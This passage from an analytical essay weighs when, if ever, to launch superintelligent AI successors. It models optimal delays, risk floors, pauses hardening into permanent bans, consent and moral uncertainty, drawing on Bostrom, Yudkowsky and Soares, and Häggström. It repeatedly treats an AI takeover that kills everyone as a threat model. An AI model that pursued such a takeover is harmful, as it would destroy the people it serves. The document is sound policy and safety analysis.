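These waits depend heavily on steady progress. Suppose instead that the risk falls to half its starting level after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on. The best wait is then about 36 years if k is 0.1 percent, about 130 years if k is 0.01 percent, and about 45,000 years if k is one in a billion.

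Even so, waiting is worthwhile only up to a point. Safety work can raise the chance of success from 80 percent to at most 100 percent, so it cannot make up for a delay that loses more than a fifth of the future's value. Losing a fifth takes about 220 years if the yearly loss, k, is 0.1 percent, and about 220 million years if k is one in a billion.

If waiting lost nothing, the successor would be like EverBetter Wine, and there would be no best launch date. But with steady progress, the risk after a century would be only about one in 190,000, so people who launched then would lose almost nothing by not waiting longer. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly advise someone who can choose any finite lifespan, but whose well-being has a ceiling, to pick a large number.

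#### With a risk floor

If waiting can't remove part of the risk, the best wait becomes shorter. With a floor of f, the formula is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[(p0 − f) × (r + k) / (k × (1 − f))]

The table again assumes a starting risk of 20 percent, with the removable part falling by 10 percent a year.

| Risk floor | k = one in a billion | k = 0.01% | k = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 years | 51 years | 29 years |
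| 10% | 154 years | 45 years | 23 years |
| 19% | 134 years | 24 years | 3 years |
| 19.9% | 112 years | 3 years | launch now |

The model can't favor never launching, because it counts only what happens after a launch. People who never build a successor add no value in it, however well they live. Its result may therefore seem backwards to the many people who would take a risk that never goes away as a reason not to launch at all.

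### When "never" could be right

Let h be the expected value of the best future that people could have without AI successors, allowing for the chance that they destroy themselves, as a share of the value of a good succession. Launching AI successors is better than never launching them only if the chance of a good succession is higher than h. If the risk of a worthless future can't be reduced below 10 percent, people should never launch if h is above 90 percent.

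In Bostrom's model for people alive today, never building AI successors is the best choice only if the risk is above about 97 percent and safety work barely reduces it.

On the impersonal view, the answer depends on how much people could do with the universe without AI successors. The table uses the population estimates from Bostrom's 2003 paper and, for people who stay on Earth, his later scenario of a steady population of one billion. It assumes that a good successor would support 10^38 minds at a time, that every life counts equally and that all futures last equally long.

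| Future without AI successors | People alive at once | Launching is better if the chance of a good succession is above |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay on Earth | 10^9 | 1 in 10^29 |
| Biological humans fill the Virgo Supercluster | 10^23 | 1 in 10^15 |
| Digital humans fill the Virgo Supercluster | 10^38 | 100% |

If people could never become digital, a total utilitarian would have to accept almost any gamble on a good successor. Even a one-in-a-million chance that digital minds can feel would hardly change this, because the digital future would still contain a billion times as many people in expectation as the biological one. Anyone who objects to betting on tiny probabilities will also object to this argument.

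But digital people could be uploads rather than AI successors. Uploads would be made by scanning human brains and running them as computer programs, and they could keep the memories, attachments and sympathies of the people they came from. Bostrom's larger number is therefore a reason to want digital minds, but not to want AI systems in charge of them.

Nobody has uploaded a human mind yet, and doing so might take centuries of research without superintelligence. Uploads would also bring dangers. A dictator could make a million copies of a loyal officer, and uploads who edited their own minds might end up with values as strange as any AI's. So even if digital humans could in principle do as well as AI successors, humanity's chance of a good digital future by itself (h) could be far below 100 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 60 percent and an AI successor has an 80 percent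 chance of creating an equally good future. Launching the successor would then be better, but not if h were 90 percent.

A decision not to launch AI successors need not be permanent. A digital civilization could settle the stars first and build successors later, if it ever became confident that they would be an improvement. Waiting would then waste far fewer resources, because people would already be using them. It could be sensible to keep postponing the launch, just as it could be sensible to leave the EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving with age, in the cellar while drinking another wine that is nearly as good.

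### Stagnation as a catastrophe

A ban that also kept people from settling space or becoming digital would be much worse on the impersonal view. It would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if nobody died early. Over a billion years, the supercluster could support 10^30 biological human lives of a century each, compared with 10^16 for a steady population of one billion on Earth. Someone who only counts lives would therefore consider permanent stagnation on Earth almost exactly as great a loss as extinction.

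Some people would be content with a future without AI successors. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer called H.F. argued that the surest way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it, and asked why people can't just accept the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter-than-human AI seriously. In the world H.F. describes, humans remain the dominant species for more than 10,000 years, nobody builds AGI or uploads a mind, and everyone dies within about a century of being born.

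Whether never building AI successors would be a catastrophe depends partly on whether value keeps growing as more good lives are added. If value levels off once a world is large, peaceful and happy, a very good civilization on Earth could have much of the value of the best possible future. That would make never building successors far more attractive, but only if life on Earth became very good, because keeping the world as it is today would preserve its poverty and disease.

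Stagnation isn't necessarily safe either. If humanity faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year from war, engineered plagues and other dangers, it would have about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. At 0.001 percent a year, its chance of surviving that long would be about 90 percent. A permanent ban on AI therefore makes sense only if there is some other way to keep those dangers very low.

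In January 2024, H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Permanent stagnation could happen without anyone planning it. Bostrom warns that a pause meant to give safety work time to catch up could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without declaring it permanent.

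One way this could happen is through ordinary procrastination. Someone who has decided to swim may stand at the edge of cold water and keep putting off getting in. Bostrom calculates that a steady discount rate would have to be about 50 percent per minute to produce this behavior. Leaders who had planned a launch for years might likewise postpone it when the date arrived, and do the same on the next date they set.

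A pause could also go on forever without anyone changing their mind. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always do best for themselves by waiting a few more decades to launch. By the time those decades have passed, new leaders will have replaced them and will have the same reason to wait.

Competition would usually prevent a permanent delay, because a rival would launch first. Bostrom is more worried about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A tightly enforced global ban would stop AI development everywhere, which may also make the ban hard to end.

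Temporary agreements have become permanent before. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, the opening article, which bans the development of superintelligence, follows the first article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990, and the pause is still in force.

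Other pauses have ended quickly. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year, and most of the work resumed. Those biologists wanted to go back to their experiments and could say what precautions would be enough. Researchers don't yet agree on what precautions would be enough for superintelligence.

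#### How much the danger matters

On the impersonal view, even a small chance of a permanent ban can outweigh the benefits of a pause. Suppose launching now has an 80 percent chance of success, launching after a pause has a 90 percent chance, and a permanent ban would be as bad as a failed launch. The pause is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11 percent. If people could still get half the value of a good succession under the ban, the limit would be 25 percent.

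A pause that cut the risk by one percentage point, from 20 to 19 percent, would be worthwhile only if it had no more than about a 1.2 percent chance of becoming permanent. Bostrom's claim that such a cut justifies a delay of ten million years assumes that the delay ends.

However, a ban is permanent in this sense only if it lasts as long as the resources people could have used. If it ended after 1,000 years, almost all of the universe that is reachable today would still be reachable. The greater danger is that humanity would die out first. The chance of extinction over those 1,000 years would be 63 percent with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, and 1 percent with a risk of 0.001 percent a year. A regime that kept its own ban on AGI couldn't use AGI to hold on to power, so a ban that lasts for centuries seems much more likely than one that lasts forever.

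People alive now have less reason to care about this difference, since nearly all of them would be dead after a century.

#### Planning the end in advance

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a perfectly rational person who can't commit to a plan may come to ruin through a series of choices that each make sense. Governments could commit by signing a treaty that bans AI successors but lapses after, say, fifteen years unless most members vote to renew it. But leaders who wanted more delay might win every vote, and if they lost one, the ban could end before anyone knew how to launch successors safely.

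The AI Futures Project's plan would slow AI development without stopping it completely. Axios reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence safely over perhaps a decade rather than a single year. Such a slowdown is less likely than a ban to become permanent, because the companies would keep their researchers and their commercial reasons to finish the work. Keeping these would also make it easier for the companies to start racing again.

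### Yudkowsky and Soares on building it eventually

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are probably the best-known supporters of a global ban. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bostrom points out that their proposed treaty has no time limit, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

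Their own writing supports his reading. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". Yudkowsky spent several years as an accelerationist before deciding that alignment wouldn't come automatically. The two reject the choice between building superintelligence now and never having it, and want people to take the time to do it properly. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, they deny arguing that AIs are bad and humans are good, and say that rushing would ruin the hope of creating good new minds. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance and flourishing on a scale that would otherwise be impossible.

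People can support a ban with no end date and still hope that it will end. A hospital may forbid an operation until surgeons can perform it safely, without knowing how many years that will take. But somebody has to be able to tell when the condition is met, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can at present. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that the alignment problem doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable, but that humans are nowhere close to solving it. They also think that if people believed they had a solution, that wouldn't be good evidence that they did, because people aren't yet intelligent enough.

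They therefore propose making people smarter first. Bostrom describes their plan as a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" who would help the world through the transition. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* calls increasing human intelligence one of the most hopeful strategies available, though neither easy nor guaranteed to work. Even if the enhanced people couldn't solve alignment, they might design better treaties and institutions.

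Genetically engineered children would take at least twenty years to grow up, so this plan requires waiting decades, though not necessarily forever. Suppose the risk stays at 95 percent for 30 years while the children grow up, then falls by 10 percent a year. If k is 0.1 percent, the best time to launch is after about 74 years. The expected value is then 92 percent of what a perfectly safe launch today would give, compared with 5 percent for launching now.

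Most people alive today would be dead by then. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest speeding up ordinary medical research, with help from narrow AI, and, when people die, preserving their brains until medicine can restore them. They think this gives sick people a better chance than a rogue superintelligence would. They may be right if a launch is almost certain to kill everyone, but nobody has revived a preserved human brain. For someone who puts that risk at 10 percent, preservation is a much worse bet than a launch.

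The plan also moves the problem of trust to a different group. If the enhanced researchers announced that they had solved alignment, everyone else would have to trust them, because they were created to judge what ordinary people couldn't. They would at least be human, and their families would die with everyone else's if they were wrong. But they could still be overconfident, disagree with one another or want superintelligence for themselves.

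## Who may accept the risk and how to combine rival moral views

Waiting decades for enhanced researchers to solve alignment might do very little harm to a healthy teenager, but most people who are now 75 would die before the launch. Bostrom's timing formula gives the best date for an average person with 40 years left, but few people match that average. Nobody has asked the world's people what date they would choose.

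### Who gains from an early launch

Bostrom points out that old, sick, poor or miserable people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. If the risk of a launch killing everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then under his formula the average person should wait 9.4 years. Someone with 60 years left should wait nearly 13 years, while someone with eight years left should want the launch now, even at 50 percent risk. A patient with six months to live should accept any risk up to about 95 percent.

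Poor people have less to lose and more to gain, provided that the benefits reach them. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth is over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, which might suggest that people there would prefer a longer wait. But they still have fewer years left on average, although this gap is much smaller than the one at birth.

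Many moral theories, including prioritarianism, give more weight to benefits that go to people who are badly off. In a society where half the people have 60 years left, half have eight, and all face the same 50 percent risk, a delay of 2.9 years gives them the most total years of life under Bostrom's formula. If each year counts double for the people with eight years left, the best delay falls to 1.1 years.

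The old may not be the worst off, though, because they have already had many years of life. Bostrom doubts that years already lived should count against anyone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim, and thinks it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. This again favours an early launch.

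On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little, so the best delay is much longer. Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 46 of the 50 years before her seventieth birthday, and a successful launch would raise that to 49. If later years count for nothing and life gets no better, she should refuse any launch with more than about a 6 percent risk. The old would lose little from a launch and gain little from longer lives, and the young would count as the worse-off group.

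Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't settle how to divide a risk between them and people who haven't yet had a long life, because that is partly a matter of fairness.

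### Häggström's demand for consent

Bostrom compares a launch to risky surgery, but surgeons normally need the patient's agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI companies need something similar. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, unlike the driver, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

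The first atomic test, in 1945, is a precedent for this. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but they thought it very unlikely and went ahead.

Giving each person a veto would stop almost any project that affects many people, so Häggström doesn't require everyone to agree. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks anything less than unanimous agreement shouldn't be called informed consent, because people who object can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, sets the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population". Häggström says Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent, and that this suggests an elitist attitude.

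People live with some risks they never agreed to. In the United States, a company can launch a rocket without asking the people who live under its path, but only if the danger to each of them is no more than about one in a million. The risks in Bostrom's models are many thousands of times higher, so it seems reasonable to ask for much stronger approval.

The approval would also have to cover the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release had a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

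Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection, that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that people can work out the consequences of each choice without first settling who should make it. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it may be more useful to ask how people should try to influence it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle any company to act on the result.

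### Preferences beyond a long and pleasant life

Kulveit also objected that life expectancy leaves out much of what people want, such as happy children, a world that doesn't end, and living in a world they understand.

Bostrom thinks concern for younger and older relatives roughly cancels out. If the old get extra weight because they are worse off, their wishes for their grandchildren also get extra weight, which slightly favours waiting. On understanding the world, he says most people already treat their devices and institutions as black boxes, and AI might explain them better. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has put off.

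That is a large concession, because many people have this wish. Häggström says he cares about future generations, and that Bostrom's analysis does not account for this. He also suggests asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most of them to ridicule the question rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. Häggström considers it paternalism to reply that they misunderstand their own interests, and thinks this paternalism is unacceptable when it means a 95 percent chance that everyone dies.

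People disagree about how strongly humans care about the distant future. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that people's behaviour shows little concern for it, since birth rates are falling and voters have put cheap fuel ahead of the climate. The commenter also cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were asked without further information did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But most participants did when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have a very long and good future. People's answers therefore depend heavily on what they are told to imagine, which supports Häggström's condition that voters be well informed.

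### Who consents to a delay?

A ten-year pause would affect people who haven't agreed to it, such as a patient with six months to live. If a majority of the world's people voted for a pause, those with decades left to live would be overruling those who don't have that long. Barnett prefers "a presumption of liberty, not caution", which would put the burden of justification on people who want to stop AI developers.

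The demand for majority consent can't apply equally to a launch and a delay. Suppose 45 percent of people want to launch, 45 percent want to wait and 10 percent are undecided. Neither option has a majority, but one of them has to happen. Requiring consent only for the launch makes waiting the default, which needs a separate justification.

The best argument is that voters can reverse a delay. People who approve a one-year pause can change their minds the next year, but nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. The pause is just as final, though, for those who die during that year. Häggström's supporters can add that freedom to innovate doesn't usually include freedom to endanger strangers, and that failing to rescue people is less serious than killing them. These seem good reasons to require a stronger justification for a launch than for a short delay. They are weaker if voters keep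 renewing the delay for decades, because by then most of the people who wanted to hurry would be dead.

Children complicate the vote too. Nearly a third of the world's people are under 18, and they have the most years to lose in a failed launch, but somebody else would have to decide for them. There is also no way to hold such a vote at present, and billions of people live in countries without free elections.

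### What the polls of 2026 asked

Opinion polls are the closest thing to a vote so far. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

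Other polls that month found similar views. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring.

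These results make it hard to claim that the American public has consented to a race. But the AP-NORC survey covered the pace of AI and the government's priorities, with no question that weighed a lower risk against lives saved by earlier cures. People who are concerned about human survival may put the danger at 1 percent or at 50 percent, and people who want to slow down may have different lengths of delay in mind. Someone might want a slower pace to protect jobs and still object to waiting ten more years for a cancer treatment. All three polls also covered only the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people.

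### How much delay is one percentage point worth?

Even informed voters would need a way to compare a cut in extinction risk with a delay. The simplest is to count deaths among people now alive. By that count, one percentage point of extinction risk is 82 million expected deaths. If superintelligence would otherwise prevent nearly all deaths, a one-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about 1.3 years at the present death rate.

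Barnett would wait one year for a ten-point cut in risk but not ten years for a one-point cut. This rate fits both choices, since it makes the first cut worth a delay of about 13 years and the second about 1.3. His disagreement with people who favour a pause and also count only the living is therefore factual. At this rate, a pause is worthwhile only if it removes at least 0.76 percentage points of risk for each year it lasts, and Barnett doubts that it would.

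Bostrom's basic model is less favourable to waiting. When the risk is low, one point is worth only about five months, because the model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. In reality only about 0.76 percent do, because much of the world's population is young and death rates rise steeply with age. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate lengthens his best delay from eight months to about 11 years. (The true answer would be a little shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.)

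On the impersonal view, the same percentage point can be worth ten million years. That figure needs a very long and secure future, and the rate is far lower under other assumptions:

| What counts | Delay worth accepting for a one-point cut in risk |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths | 1.3 years |
| People now alive, if supervised AI makes treatments only 3 years late in a 10-year pause | 4.4 years |
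| Future people too, discounted at 1% a year | 1 year |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk of extinction every century | 4 years |
| Future people too, with a 0.1% yearly background risk that superintelligence would remove | 10 years |
| Future people too, with a billion secure years | 10 million years |

Counting future people therefore doesn't by itself justify an enormous delay. Someone who counts them but expects civilization to stay very dangerous gets nearly the same rate as someone who ignores them. The two still disagree about a worthless future that begins only after everyone now alive has died.

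Häggström shows that counting future people makes a large difference even when the risk is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. If Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth is included, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future lives but has come to think it a detour, because an AI that might kill everyone by 2030 is alarming enough without considering people a million years from now.

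### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Many people are unsure whether possible future lives should count. They could treat this like any other uncertainty and maximize expected value across moral theories, weighting the value each theory gives an option by their confidence in that theory.

If only people now alive count, Barnett's ten-year delay for a one-percentage-point cut in risk loses a net 538 million lives. If 10^16 possible future lives also count, it gains 100 trillion. Someone who weights each view by their confidence in it should favour the delay even if they are 99.9 percent sure that only existing people matter, because 0.1 percent of 100 trillion is 100 billion. They should reject it only if their confidence that future lives also count is below about one in 190,000.

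So a person can be nearly certain of one theory and still always have to act on another, only because the other involves bigger numbers. This resembles the objection to betting on tiny probabilities. The method also assumes that the theories share a unit of value, so that saving a life under one is worth as much as creating a life under the other. Neither theory implies this, though it may seem natural.

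Someone might also give some weight to the view that AI successors would use the universe better than humans, which would make preventing a takeover a huge loss. If that loss cancelled out the huge loss other views expect from a takeover, the decision would depend on the deaths of people now alive after all. A theory that absolutely forbids risking people's lives without consent is hard to include in this sum because the wrong it forbids has no obvious numerical value. Treating that wrong as infinite would make the theory outweigh all the others.

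A "moral parliament" is meant to avoid such takeovers. Bostrom proposed it in 2009, drawing on work with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Under simple majority rule, a theory with 51 percent of the seats would win every time. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, which gives the larger delegations a reason to make deals. In reply to critics of his 2026 paper, Bostrom said the view that counts only existing people might be one "caucus" in such a parliament.

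The parliament would probably accept a delay of a few years if safety were improving steadily. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Even with Bostrom's high death rate, waiting five years lowers life expectancy only from 1,120 to 1,094 years, and it raises the chance of success from 80 to 88 percent. Delegates for the distant future would value that gain highly. In exchange for the delay, they might offer more money for supervised medical AI or a fixed date for ending the pause. Delegates for the living would oppose a century's delay much more strongly, since nearly everyone they represent would die before it ended. A century's delay could still maximize expected value if waiting lost almost none of the future.

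Delegates for the living and delegates for the distant future both want to wait a year if doing so removes two percentage points of risk, and neither group does if it removes none. They disagree when waiting reduces the risk only slightly. If a year removed a tenth of a point, delegates for the living would be giving up as many as 62 million lives to save 8 million, while delegates for the distant future would still think it well worth waiting.
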